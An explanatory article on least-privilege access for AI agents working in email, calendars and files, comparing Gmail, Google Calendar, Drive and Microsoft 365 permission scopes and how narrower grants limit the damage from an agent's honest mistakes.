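# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents connected to email, calendars and documents

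## How an assistant gets access to an account

An AI assistant that works in someone's email, calendar or documents combines a language model with ordinary software. The model reads the owner's request and picks a step, such as searching the mailbox. The software carries it out by sending a request to the provider, the company that hosts the account. An assistant that chains many such steps on its own is usually called an agent. The owner or an administrator gives the software permissions beforehand, which determine what the assistant can read, send, change or delete. The model's choices don't change those permissions. Under least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, a program should have only the permissions its task needs.

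Software commonly gets these permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow an app to act in an account without giving it the password. Before OAuth, an app needed the password to read someone's mail. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. Apps had to store the password, typically in readable form. Users couldn't limit which data an app reached or for how long, and they could shut out one app only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth instead gives each app a separate credential with its own limits. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a revision still in draft in September 2026, adds later security corrections to the standard and keeps its basic design.

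### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types "summarise this week's mail from my landlord" into an assistant that has no access to their mailbox. The app first needs a connector, the component that links an assistant to a service such as a mail provider. To set it up, the app sends the user's browser to a page at the provider, along with a list of the scopes it wants (named permissions, such as "read mail"). Each provider defines its own scopes, because OAuth doesn't specify any, so a user can divide access only as finely as the provider's list allows. One scope for reading would be enough for the landlord's mail, but the app may also ask for permission to send and delete mail if its developer wants it to write replies and tidy the mailbox.

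The provider signs the user in and shows a consent screen, the page on which a user or an administrator approves the requested scopes. The password goes to the provider alone, and the app never sees it. The provider may also issue fewer scopes than the app requested, in which case it has to tell the app which ones it issued. The whole set of scopes that an app ends up holding for an account, with any limits attached, is its grant. (The OAuth documents also use "authorization grant" in a narrower sense, for the temporary credential in the next step.)

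After the user approves access, the provider sends the browser back to the app with a short-lived code, which the app exchanges for tokens. The app attaches the access token to every request for data. This token covers particular scopes, expires soon, and in its usual form works for anyone who holds it. Many providers also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the app uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The app sends the refresh token only to the provider's token-issuing server, not to the server that holds the mail. The new access tokens can have the same scopes or narrower ones, but not wider ones. An assistant that someone connected in March for one summary may therefore still be able to read their mail in November.

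The model becomes involved only at this point, when the app gives it a list of tools. Each tool performs one operation, such as "search mail" or "create draft", and is listed with a description and the details it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that follows. The model produces a structured call, the host program executes it, and the result goes back to the model and may influence its next step. For the landlord's mail, the call would name the search tool, the landlord's address and the dates of the current week. The app attaches the access token and sends the request on.

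Some tools come from the assistant's developer. Others come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to models through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol has a specification for making requests to restricted servers on an owner's behalf, but support for it is optional, so the owner cannot tell how access works just from knowing that the assistant uses an MCP server.

When the request arrives, the mail server must check that the token has not expired, that it covers the requested data and that it carries the right scope. If so, the server returns the landlord's messages, the app passes them to the model, and the model writes the summary. If the model had called a delete tool with a read-only token, the server would have returned an "insufficient_scope" error and would not have deleted the mail.

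### Why the refusal holds when an instruction fails

The server checks whether the token permits the request, without using the conversation, the prompt or the model's reasoning. If the model takes "clear these out of my way" to mean "delete these", or loses track of a warning the owner typed forty messages earlier, the request still arrives with the same token and gets the same response. Only a new approval can expand the token's permissions, so the model cannot expand them by retrying or rephrasing the call. However, the server's refusal may name the missing scope, the app may then show the user another consent screen, and a user in a hurry may click "allow".

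An instruction such as "never delete anything" is text that the model processes along with the rest of the conversation. It makes a delete call less likely, which is often enough. But if the model makes the call anyway and the token permits deletion, the instruction can't stop it, because the server never receives the instruction. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent: the software enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the software allows.

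Claude Code's rules sit in the app, between the model and whatever it acts on. They work whether or not the model follows its instructions, but they can depend on how a request is written. A rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same upload when the model puts an extra option between those two words. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. Similarly, a mail app may hold a broad token but offer its model only a search tool. This limits the model until a developer adds a second tool or a bug lets another call through, and the mail server will then accept any call the token permits. A check at the mail server covers every call that uses the token.

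OWASP, a group that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that the systems receiving requests check them against policy, rather than relying on a model to judge whether an action is allowed. In its example, an assistant needs to read a mailbox to summarise incoming mail, but the developer has chosen a plugin that can also send. OWASP offers three remedies, which are a plugin that can only read, an OAuth session with a read-only scope, and a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. The read-only scope is the one that still prevents sending if the plugin is badly chosen and the user is not paying attention. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency third in the 2026 edition.

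None of this helps with a request that the grant permits. Surapani and colleagues point out that the party that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different. The service receives a valid token from a known app but has no record of what the owner wanted. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond OAuth* that the server cannot distinguish one action taken with a token from any other that the scope permits. The grant therefore protects the account only to the extent that it matches the task.

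### Least privilege, and four ways to narrow a grant

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which held that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Any authority beyond that is over-privilege. The paper's first reason for the principle was to limit damage from accident or error, and improper use came second. The principle therefore suits assistants that make mistakes at least as well as it suits defence against intruders.

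In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that systems should deny access by default and list what they permit, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If someone forgets to permit something necessary, the program fails and its user complains, but nobody notices a missing prohibition because everything still works. This helps to explain why over-privilege tends to last. An assistant without a scope it needs fails on its first task, while one with an unneeded permission to delete may run for a year before anyone notices.

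Hardt and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege to OAuth. They say that an app should request only the scope it needs, and that a token should have only the privileges its use requires. In internet standards, "should" is a strong recommendation but weaker than "must", so an app that asks for too much does not violate the protocol.

There are four ways to make a grant smaller, and they work independently of one another.

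A grant can be limited **by operation**, so that it allows reading but not sending, or drafting but not deleting. This is the kind of limit that scopes express most naturally. For the landlord summary, it prevents most of the possible damage without interfering with the task.

Access can be limited by object, so that the grant covers one file, one folder or one mailbox. An assistant that needs only the landlord's messages but has read-only access to the whole mailbox can still open bank statements and medical letters. Limiting the grant to a folder of the landlord's messages would prevent this. Hardt and colleagues recommend restricting access tokens to particular resources as well as particular actions. When a token is restricted this way, the server must refuse any other request that uses it.

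A grant can limit who may receive what the assistant sends or shares. The simplest form is a recipient allowlist, a fixed list of addresses or channels the assistant may send to.

**By time.** The grant ends after an hour, a day or a finished task. The landlord summary needs perhaps a minute of access.

All four are older than OAuth. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described systems that let a file's owner set read and write permissions separately for each user. They imagined an owner who wants a file open only on weekdays between nine and four, and a taxpayer who shows income records to an adviser but wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They had little to offer the taxpayer, because systems that controlled information after its release were rare then and their mechanisms were incomplete.

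Restricting recipients is still difficult, because a scope normally names an operation and leaves its details open. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and approval covers any amount to anyone. Similarly, an agent asked to "send the landlord my meter reading" needs permission to send email, which, without further limits, lets it send anything to any address.

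Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes cannot close this gap. The possible combinations of sums and payees are endless, and some values are unknown until an earlier step has run, as when a user asks to transfer a quarter of the account balance. An extension to OAuth lets an app request approval for specific values, but they object that every call would then need its own approval, and users who receive many requests stop reading them. This argument is persuasive against exact authorisation of every call, but weaker against coarse limits. An owner who cannot foresee every message can often still list the few people an assistant should ever write to, and such a list blocks messages to strangers without requiring approval for each email.

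### Unintended actions

Most of the failures discussed here don't require an attacker. An unintended action is something an agent does that its owner did not want, while doing the owner's work and using authority it actually has. OWASP classifies such cases as excessive agency, whatever made the model go wrong, and lists a poorly performing model and a harmless but badly written prompt among the common causes.

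An assistant can make harmful mistakes while carrying out ordinary requests. If the account owner asks it to clear out old newsletters, it might also delete the tenancy agreement because the letting agency sent it through a bulk-mail service. If the owner asks it to reply to Anna, meaning the landlord, it might send details of a rent dispute to the Anna in accounts. A request to share the boiler manual with the plumber might lead it to create a link that opens the whole household folder to anyone with the link.

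A narrower grant would have changed each outcome. Without permission to delete, the first assistant could only have suggested candidates for deletion, so it would have listed the agreement by mistake but not deleted it. If the second assistant had lacked permission to send, its reply to the wrong Anna would have stayed a draft. An allowlist would have blocked the reply unless that colleague was also on it. If the third assistant's grant had covered only the boiler manual, its link could still have been too public, but it would have exposed nothing else.

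In all three cases the assistant makes the same mistake as before but does less damage. Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't improve its judgement. A read-only assistant that summarises the landlord's mail can still miss the message announcing a rent increase, or get the date wrong, and an owner who trusts the summary will be misinformed. The permissions must also include whatever the task requires, so an assistant that deletes newsletters has to be able to delete. The owner can confine it to one folder or insist on seeing the list first, but the permission to delete would cover a tenancy agreement in that folder as well as the newsletters, and the model chooses between them.

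## Google's permissions for mail, calendar and files

No Gmail scope would confine that newsletter assistant to one folder. Gmail's scopes separate reading from sending and deleting, but each one applies to the whole mailbox. The scopes for Drive, Google's file storage service, can limit access to a single document, and Calendar's scopes are finer than Gmail's but coarser than Drive's. A developer can therefore get much closer to least privilege with files than with email.

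### Gmail, from metadata to full access

Google lists fourteen Gmail scopes. Four work only in add-ons (small programs that run beside an open message), and three cover importing mail and changing settings. An assistant that handles mail on its own will usually request one or more of the remaining seven, which this table lists roughly from narrow to broad.

| Scope | What the app can read | Send email | Move mail to the trash | Delete for good |
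|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Headers and labels of every message, but no message text | No | No | No |
| gmail.labels | The list of labels | No | No | Labels, but no messages |
| gmail.readonly | Every message and attachment, and the settings | No | No | No |
| gmail.send | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts | Yes | No | Drafts |
| gmail.modify | Every message and attachment | Yes | Yes | Drafts; other mail only by way of the trash |
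| Full access | Everything | Yes | Yes | Everything |

The metadata scope lets an app see who wrote to whom, when, and under what subject line. The app can use this to count unanswered messages or find everything a landlord sent in May. But a subject line such as "Your biopsy results" still gives away much of the message.

The gmail.labels scope lets an app create, rename or delete labels, but gives it no access to the messages under them. Filing a message under a label counts as changing the message, and *Google OAuth scopes*, a guide from Nylas, a company that connects apps to mail services, lists gmail.modify as the scope for changing messages. An assistant that only files newsletters under "Newsletters" therefore needs a scope that also lets it send mail and put any message in the trash.

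The read-only scope is enough for the landlord summary, but it also lets the app read every other message. The gmail.send scope lets the app send mail to anyone but not read any messages, including replies. It suits a shop's order confirmations better than an assistant, which needs to read mail to answer it.

The gmail.compose scope lets an app send email as well as draft it, though the name suggests only drafting. Google describes the scope as "Manage drafts and send emails", and Nylas lists it among the scopes that allow sending a new message or a saved draft. Knit's *Gmail Scopes*, a reference table from another integration company, gives its purpose as "Create and open email drafts" and leaves out sending. A developer who relied on that description would wrongly believe that only the account owner could send the app's drafts.

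Gmail has no ordinary scope that allows drafting but not sending. An assistant with permission to draft replies can therefore also send one to the wrong person, unless the app prevents it, for example by giving the model a "create draft" tool but no tool for sending. Google's own servers for agents request both gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, even though in Google's example the agent only saves a draft for the owner to review.

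The gmail.modify permission lets an app read, write and send mail, and do almost anything to existing messages except delete them immediately and permanently. The app can still move messages to the trash, where Gmail deletes them after 30 days, so the owner has about a month to notice a mistake. This grace period doesn't apply to drafts, which Gmail permanently removes as soon as an app deletes them.

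Full access adds immediate deletion, and Google tells developers to request it only if they need to bypass the trash, since narrower scopes cover everything else. Google's *Restricted Scopes* also lists any use of IMAP, POP3 and SMTP under full access. These are the older protocols that ordinary mail programs use to collect and send messages. A developer who builds an assistant on a general-purpose email library, so that it works with many providers, will probably connect through those protocols and will then be able to erase the mailbox, even if the assistant never deletes anything.

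The table omits three Gmail scopes. The first, gmail.insert, lets an app add messages to the mailbox without sending them. The second, gmail.settings.basic, lets an app change settings and create filters. A mistaken filter can do more harm than a mistaken reply because it keeps acting on new mail after the assistant has finished. If it archives everything containing the word "invoice", the owner may miss bills for months. The third, gmail.settings.sharing, controls who else may manage the mailbox, and only administrators' software can use it.

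Google also sorts its scopes by sensitivity and reviews apps more strictly if they request scopes in the higher categories. The categories reflect how much of the user's data an app can see, so they are a poor guide to the risk of unintended actions. Google classifies gmail.metadata as "restricted", the highest category, even though an app with that scope can't change anything. It puts gmail.send one step lower, in "sensitive", although an app with that scope could email the wrong person and nobody could take the message back. Because gmail.compose is also restricted, a developer who only wants to save drafts faces a stricter review than one who asks to send mail.

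### Calendar, and invitations as a way of sending

An assistant that only has to find a free hour on Thursday needs just the calendar.freebusy scope, which shows when the owner is busy but not why. The broader calendar.events.readonly scope lets an app read the events on all the owner's calendars, including their titles, notes and guests. Google describes calendar.readonly, which is broader still, as permission to see and download any calendar the user can access. None of these scopes lets an app change anything.

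The main scope for editing is calendar.events, which lets an app view and change events on all the user's calendars. The narrower calendar.events.owned covers only calendars the user owns, so an assistant with that scope couldn't access a team calendar that somebody else had shared. Both scopes let the app create, change and delete events, without Gmail's separation between changing items and permanently deleting them. The broadest scope, "calendar", also lets the app share whole calendars with other people or permanently delete them.

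An app that can create Google Calendar events can use them to send email, although no Calendar scope mentions email. The request that creates an event can include guests' addresses and a setting called sendUpdates, which controls whether Google notifies all guests, only those who don't use Google Calendar, or nobody. If the app chooses to notify all guests, Google emails each of them an invitation with the event's title and description, where the app can put any text. Changing or cancelling the event can trigger more emails.

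Suppose the owner asks an assistant with calendar.events and no Gmail scope to "find half an hour with Anna about the rent". It picks the wrong Anna, a colleague in accounts, titles the event "Dispute over rent arrears", pastes a summary of the quarrel into the description and notifies all guests. The colleague now has the details in her inbox. Even if the owner had refused gmail.send to prevent such mistakes, the assistant could still send information through calendar notifications. The app could prevent this by always setting sendUpdates to notify nobody or by removing guests from every request before sending it. Again, the app would have to enforce this limit, because the scope covers events both with and without guests.

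Some tasks need only narrower permissions. An answer in *Scope issue Calendar API*, a thread in Google's developer forum, recommends three scopes for an app that must avoid scheduling conflicts without reading the user's events. They let the app check when the user is busy, list the user's calendars, and write only to a separate calendar it has created. An assistant with these scopes can put suggested events on its own calendar for the user to copy across, and its mistakes don't affect the user's existing events. However, the scopes don't limit whom the assistant can invite to events on its own calendar.

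### Drive, as a whole or file by file

The broadest scope for files, drive, allows an app, in Google's words, to "see, edit, create, and delete all of your Google Drive files". The drive.file scope allows the same actions, but only on "the specific Google Drive files you use with this app". Other scopes cover the whole Drive but allow less. For example, drive.readonly lets an app read every file, and drive.metadata.readonly lets it see information about files but not their contents. Google recommends drive.file and classes it as non-sensitive.

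The drive.file scope covers files that the app created, that the user opened with the app, or that the user chose in a file picker. Google provides a picker, a window in which the user browses their Drive and selects items. Koleda (2019) explained in a developers' forum post, *drive.file scope*, that the app has access as soon as the user clicks "Select", with no further approval. The app gets no access to files that the user only scrolled past.

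This is much closer to how people think about permission than a list of scopes. An owner who wants a summary of the lease selects the lease, and by selecting it consents to the access. Google (2024) announced a quicker option, in which the app can open the picker at the particular files it wants and the user only has to confirm them. An assistant that knows which document it needs could ask for that one by name. Google doesn't let desktop and mobile apps request any other scope together with drive.file, so a developer can't add a request for the whole mailbox to the step where the user picks a document.

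The picker limits which files an app can access, but not what the app can do with them. An assistant that was supposed to summarise a lease can also rewrite or delete it. According to Google's *Scopes*, a guide for add-on developers, access lasts until the user deauthorises the app. Someone who picks a file a week for a year will have given the app access to about fifty files, most of them for tasks that finished long ago.

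A user also has to be present to select the files. In *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a discussion about rclone, a command-line program that copies files between storage services, one contributor couldn't see how a user would choose files to share with it. An agent that runs overnight has the same problem. If it needs a second document, it has to wait until the owner wakes up, unless its developer requested access to the whole Drive beforehand.

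When a user picks a folder, the app doesn't get access to the files inside it, according to developers' forum reports. In *Google Drive API permission to children files*, a developer wanted users to choose a folder that might hold thousands of files, several levels deep. After the user picked it, the app could see the folder but none of its contents. The developer found no way to pass the permission down to the files or make the picker select them all at once. Other developers have reported the same problem. Google could change this behaviour, but the reports fit its wording, which refers to specific files.

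A picked folder does give an app a place to save files. Google (2013) recommended the picker for this purpose, since an app needs only drive.file to write new files into a folder the user has selected. The assistant could save its summary of the lease in "Household" and read that summary later because it had created the file. It could not read the lease itself, in the same folder, until the owner picked the lease separately.

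This gap helps to explain some of the broad grants. "Work with the files in this folder" is an ordinary request, but the scope that Google recommends doesn't give access to those files. A developer can either make the user select each file, including any added later, or request the whole-drive scope, which works immediately but exposes everything else in the user's drive.

### What the scopes cannot express

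People already organise their mail by label, correspondent and date, so these are the most natural ways to limit access to a mailbox. Gmail's scopes don't support any of these limits, so an owner can't let an assistant read only the mail labelled "Flat", only the landlord's messages, or only what has arrived since Monday.

An app can search that way, as it does for the landlord summary, but the limit applies only to that request. If the model leaves the address out of its next search, the same read-only token lets it read the bank's messages too. Developers can build the filter into the connector, so that every search includes the landlord's address whatever the model writes. This works as long as no other tool bypasses the filter.

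Elsewhere, Google defines some permissions by the kind of object. One Drive scope covers only files that Google Meet, its video-call service, created or edited, and calendar.events.owned depends on who owns the calendar. These categories are the same for every user, whereas "messages from my landlord" means something different in each mailbox, and Google could not write a separate scope for every possible correspondent. The file picker avoids this problem by keeping the scope general and letting the user choose the files. A label picker for Gmail could work in the same way. The mailbox owner would choose the label "Flat", and Google would record that choice alongside the scope and check every request against it. Gmail doesn't offer such a picker, though it looks technically no more unusual than what Drive already does.

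Gmail's scopes can't limit recipients either: gmail.send covers every address.

### Add-ons that see only the open message

Google has mail permissions narrower than the whole mailbox, and recommends some of them for most uses. They are for add-ons, which appear in a panel beside the open message. One lets an add-on read the message's metadata, such as its subject and recipients. Another lets it read the message's content when the user does something in the panel, such as choosing a menu item. A third, gmail.addons.current.message.readonly, covers the open message and the rest of its thread.

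Google enforces the limit with a short-lived token. When the user opens a message and the add-on runs, Gmail gives the add-on the token and the message's identifier. The add-on needs the token to fetch anything, and Gmail refuses requests for other messages. If the model behind the panel requested the bank's emails while the user had the landlord's message open, the request would fail.

The consent screen doesn't make clear that the narrow scope covers only the open thread. Users see a request to "View your email messages when the add-on is running", which someone could easily take to mean all of them. To the person approving it, the scope therefore looks much like gmail.readonly, which covers the whole mailbox, perhaps twenty years of mail.

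Another add-on scope, gmail.addons.current.action.compose, covers writing. Google describes it in the guide for add-on developers as a way to create drafts and replies temporarily, but in its list of Gmail scopes as "Manage drafts and send emails when you interact with the add-on". It is safer to assume that the scope allows sending. It works only while the user is interacting with the add-on, so the add-on can't use it to send emails while the user is away.

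Similar scopes can limit an add-on for Docs, Sheets or Slides to the open file, and one for Calendar to reading or editing the open event. All of these scopes suit an assistant that helps with whatever is on the screen, but they're of little use to one that has to find things. Google directs developers who need to search the mailbox to gmail.readonly. If the landlord's messages this week were in one thread, the owner could open it and get the summary, but if they were spread across six, the owner would have to open all six, and the summary might save little effort.

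### A separate account for the agent

The other way around the gaps is to give the agent its own account and share things with it, as people do with a colleague. The agent then works in its own mailbox and Drive, where even a broad grant exposes little, and reaches the owner's material only through ordinary sharing.

Google adopted this design in October 2026. *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) introduced the Gemini agent, a general assistant that works across Google's office programs and those of other companies. A business can also deploy it as a "coworker agent" with a defined role in a team. *Agentes compañeros Gemini* (Blanco, 2026) reports that such an agent gets an email address, a calendar, a Drive and an entry in the company directory, and quotes Google's statement that these agents "only have access to the context that you or your team members provide". At the time, Google had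 limited the agent to business customers in a private preview, according to *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026).

To set one up, an administrator creates the account, and a member of the team shares a project folder with the agent's address. Unlike drive.file, ordinary sharing gives the agent access to the files in the folder, including those people add later, and lets the person sharing it choose the agent's role. As a viewer, for example, the agent can read the lease but can't change it. Calendar sharing works similarly. An owner can share one calendar and keep the others private, and can show the agent either full details or only free and busy times.

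Mail is more awkward because Gmail can't share a single label with another account. However, the owner can create a filter that forwards every message from the landlord's address to the agent. This limits the agent's access to mail from one correspondent, which no scope can do. The agent receives copies, so the originals remain if it deletes them. It replies from its own address and under its own name, so the landlord can see who wrote, though some owners will dislike this arrangement.

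Blanco retells a story from a developers' blog in which a product manager connected an assistant to an entire Drive to prepare a quarterly summary. Hours later an engineer asked the same assistant for a weekly digest, which included a passage from a confidential draft about the manager's salary. Blanco warns that outsiders can't verify the anecdote. The mechanism is still plausible, because a model that can read the confidential draft must rely on its own judgement to keep it out of the digest. An agent with a separate account and access to only one shared project folder could not have read the draft.

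However, a shared agent can bring the problem back. If the director shares a folder of pay reviews with the team's agent and the engineer then asks it for a digest, one model can again read both sets of files. Google's statement refers to whatever the user or other team members provide, so the agent's access grows with each person who shares something, and perhaps no one on the team knows its full extent. To account for this, Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* ties a team assistant's access to the channel where people talk to it. The same assistant might have read-only access to a company's data warehouse in a general channel and permission to write to it in the data team's private channel.

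Anthropic points out that revoking the agent's identity ends its access. If the agent has its own Google account, the owner can also stop sharing one folder without affecting the rest. Microsoft uses the same basic model, in which agents with their own identities can open only what people share with them.

A separate account doesn't limit what the agent may do with its own email. It can still write to strangers and attach anything it has permission to read. The separate account does change how much the agent can attach and whose name is on the message.

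### Three replies from a mailbox of 20,000 messages

Suppose a mailbox holds 20,000 messages and five unfinished drafts. Three threads, with 12 messages in total, need replies. The owner asks an agent to draft the replies and intends to check and send them personally.

The table shows the worst that could happen under each grant. It assumes that the app gives the model a tool for every operation the app's token allows, that the model makes whatever mistakes it can, and that nobody stops it in time. The table omits the metadata and labels scopes because they don't let an app open the messages or save a reply.

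| Grant | Can the agent do the task? | Messages it can read | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Partly: it shows the replies in its own window and the owner pastes them into Gmail | 20,000 | A reply contains private details from an unrelated message, and the owner sends it without noticing |
| gmail.send | No: it can't read what it should answer | 0 | It sends mistaken emails to any number of people |
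| gmail.readonly and gmail.compose | Yes | 20,000 | It emails the contents of any message to anyone, and erases the five drafts |
| gmail.modify | Yes | 20,000 | The same, and all 20,000 messages go to the trash, where the owner has 30 days to rescue them |
| Full access | Yes | 20,000 | The same, but all 20,000 messages are gone at once |
| Add-on scopes for the open thread and for drafting | Yes, if the owner opens each thread | 12 | It emails the contents of a thread to the wrong people |
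| Separate account, with the three threads forwarded to it | Yes, but it has to send its drafts to the owner | 12 | It emails the contents of the threads to the wrong people from its own address; the owner's mailbox is untouched |

Among the ordinary scopes, gmail.readonly and gmail.compose together are the narrowest choice that lets the agent save drafts in the owner's mailbox. A developer might choose gmail.modify instead, to request one scope rather than two, since it covers everything the pair does. The agent would draft the same three replies, and the owner would normally notice no difference. But gmail.modify also lets the agent move messages to the trash, which the task doesn't require, so 20,000 messages could end up there if something went wrong. With full access, the agent could also delete them permanently, without the 30 days in which the owner can recover messages from the trash.

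A short series of mistakes could cause loss on that scale. Composio, which supplies ready-made tools for agents, offers one that changes the labels on up to 1,000 messages in a single request, so 20 requests would be enough to archive the entire mailbox. Another of its tools permanently deletes messages in bulk. In that tool's description, Composio says to get explicit confirmation from the user and check some of the messages first. This is sensible advice, but Gmail doesn't enforce it.

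Deletion is easier to restrict than reading or sending, since leaving out two scopes removes almost all of it. The task concerns 12 messages, or 0.06 per cent of the mailbox, but every ordinary scope that can open those 12 can also open the other 19,988. Every row except the first still allows sending, because Google combines it with drafting. An owner who wants to approve each email can accept the read-only grant and paste in the three replies by hand, which takes perhaps a minute. Pasting thirty a day would be a nuisance, and the owner would instead have to rely on the app to keep its send tool away from the model.

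The narrowest grants can also make the replies worse. If the landlord had already agreed to a lower rent in another thread, an agent limited to the 12 messages can't see that thread and may draft a reply accepting the wrong figure. With gmail.readonly, it could search for the earlier agreement. The owner can open or forward the missing thread, but only after realising that it matters.

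## Microsoft 365's limits by mailbox, site and file

In Microsoft 365, an administrator can limit an app to specific mailboxes, document sites or files. An agent can also have permission to draft mail but not send it, which no ordinary Gmail scope allows. These limits take more work to set up than Google's file picker, and they have no effect if the app still has a broader permission for the same data.

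### Acting for a user, or for the app itself

Apps reach mail, files and chats through Microsoft Graph, a common interface to the data in Microsoft 365. Microsoft calls scopes "permissions" and has two main types. A delegated permission lets an app act for a signed-in user and do only what that user is allowed to do. An application permission belongs to the app itself and works without a signed-in user.

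Mail.Read exists as both a delegated and an application permission. The delegated version lets an assistant read the mailbox of the person who signed in, while the application version lets a background agent read every mailbox in the organisation. An administrator who sees only the name "Mail.Read" in a list can't tell which version an app has.

With delegated access, what an app can open depends on the user's own access as well as the app's permission. In Microsoft's example, Tom uses an app with the delegated permission Files.Read.All. Despite the "All", the app can open only files that Tom owns or that someone has shared with him or his team. If Files.Read.All is granted as an application permission instead, the app can open every file in the organisation.

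Users can approve many delegated permissions for their own data, unless their organisation reserves that decision. Only an administrator in one of two senior roles can approve application permissions. Microsoft also provides a special kind of identity for agents and blocks some high-risk permissions for it, so even those administrators cannot grant them.

An agent can sort one person's mail overnight without an application permission. If the user also approves the offline_access permission, the app gets a refresh token and can keep working in that user's account while the user is away, without exceeding that user's access.

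### Reading, changing and sending mail

Microsoft has four basic mail permissions, each of which exists in both types.

| Permission | What the app can read | Create, change and delete mail | Send mail | Nearest Gmail scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail.ReadBasic | Messages without their text, previews or attachments | No | No | gmail.metadata |
| Mail.Read | Every message | No | No | gmail.readonly |
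| Mail.ReadWrite | Every message | Yes | No | None |
| Mail.Send | Nothing | No, except to save a copy of what it sends | Yes | gmail.send |

Variants ending in ".Shared" extend delegated access to mail that colleagues have shared with the user. None of the four can limit an app to one folder or one correspondent.

Permission to change mail doesn't include permission to send it. An agent with Mail.ReadWrite can save draft replies for its owner to check, but if the model tries to send one, Microsoft's server rejects the request. In Gmail, only the app itself could block the reply from being sent.

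However, Mail.ReadWrite allows both drafting and deletion, and Microsoft has no permission for drafting alone. In the mailbox of 20,000 messages, an agent with Gmail's read-only and compose scopes could email any message to anyone, but could delete only drafts. With Mail.ReadWrite, it could delete all 20,000 messages but couldn't send any email. Microsoft's division of permissions probably suits an owner who wants to check every reply, since a backup can restore deleted mail but can't undo sending a message to a stranger. Someone who keeps the only copies of important contracts in an inbox might prefer Google's.

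Mail.ReadWrite has also allowed apps to rewrite received messages. An agent tidying the subject lines of emails about a dispute with a landlord could have altered the mailbox owner's record of what the landlord wrote. According to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), from 31 December 2026 apps will need a new permission, Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite, to change the subject, text or recipients of any message that isn't a draft. Only an administrator can approve this permission. Microsoft enforces the change at the server, so it also narrows grants that organisations approved years ago.

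### Confining an app to chosen mailboxes

Application permissions for mail cover the whole organisation by default. Microsoft (2022) acknowledged that this "leads to over-privileged applications" when it introduced role-based access control for applications in Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365. With this feature, an administrator can give an app a role, such as reading mail, over a chosen set of mailboxes. Microsoft fully released it in July 2023.

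Suppose a housing association has 400 mailboxes. Staff share three of them, for repairs, lettings and complaints. The association wants a background agent to read what arrives in those three and draft replies for staff to send. Following Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, an administrator would take these steps:

1. Put the three mailboxes in a group, and create a management scope, which is a saved filter that selects the group's members.
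2. Create a record in Exchange that points to the agent's identity in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory and sign-in service.
3. Choose the role "Application Mail.ReadWrite", which allows reading and drafting but not sending.
4. Assign the role to the agent, with the management scope attached.
5. Run a test command against one mailbox inside the scope and one outside it.

Exchange now checks both the mailbox and the action in each request. The agent can save a draft in the repairs mailbox, but if the model mixes up two addresses and requests the director's mail, Exchange denies access.

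Within the three mailboxes, the agent can still read and delete everything, including complaints from ten years ago. The role matters as much as the choice of mailboxes. "Application Exchange Full Access" over the same three would also let the agent send mail and change calendars, contacts and settings. None of the roles limits whom an agent can email.

The filter can also use a mailbox property instead of a group. In one of Microsoft's examples, an app can read calendars only for users the organisation has marked as Canadian. This saves work, but the app's access grows whenever somebody marks another mailbox, perhaps without thinking of the app.

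### When the broad permission stays in place

The administrator may have already approved Mail.ReadWrite as an application permission in Entra ID during a trial, because that was the quickest way to get the housing association's agent running. If that approval is still in place after the five steps, the agent can still read and change all 400 mailboxes.

Exchange and Entra ID grant permissions independently, and an app can do whatever either one allows, which Microsoft describes as a union. If an app already has access to 400 mailboxes through Entra ID, assigning it three of them in Exchange changes nothing. The app is limited to those three only after the administrator removes the broad permission from Entra ID.

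The table follows the agent through the setup and through two likely mistakes.

| State of the agent's permissions | Mailboxes it can read | Mailboxes it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Broad Mail.ReadWrite from the trial | 400 | 400 |
| Narrow Mail.ReadWrite added, broad Mail.ReadWrite still there | 400 | 400 |
| Narrow Mail.ReadWrite, with a broad Mail.Read still there | 400 | 3 |
| Narrow Mail.ReadWrite only | 3 | 3 |
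| Narrow Mail.ReadWrite only, but the mailboxes are in a group inside the chosen group | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the two permissions have different names, so an administrator looking for a duplicate of Mail.ReadWrite could miss the problem. The agent can no longer damage the other 397 mailboxes, but it might still quote the director's mail in a draft to a tenant.

The test command doesn't reveal a leftover broad permission, because it doesn't check permissions from Entra ID. It would report the director's mailbox as out of scope even though the agent could still open it. A better test is to request a message from that mailbox with the agent's own credentials and see whether Exchange blocks the request. The administrator may have to wait before trying this, since Exchange can take 30 minutes to two hours to apply a change.

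Someone would quickly notice the mistake in the last row. Exchange counts only direct members of the group, so the agent can't open any mailbox and fails on its first task. A leftover broad permission causes no such failure, so it can go unnoticed, like the missing prohibitions that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

Microsoft's instructions for moving apps from an older system of mailbox limits have the administrator add the narrow assignment first and remove the broad permission afterwards, so that the app keeps working throughout. Only the removal reduces access, but it comes near the end and is easy to forget because the app works just as well if the administrator skips that step. Practical 365's *Extending RBAC for Applications to Managed Identities* uses the opposite order in its example, removing the broad Calendars.Read permission before setting up access to chosen room calendars.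 This risks a short interruption but makes any error visible.

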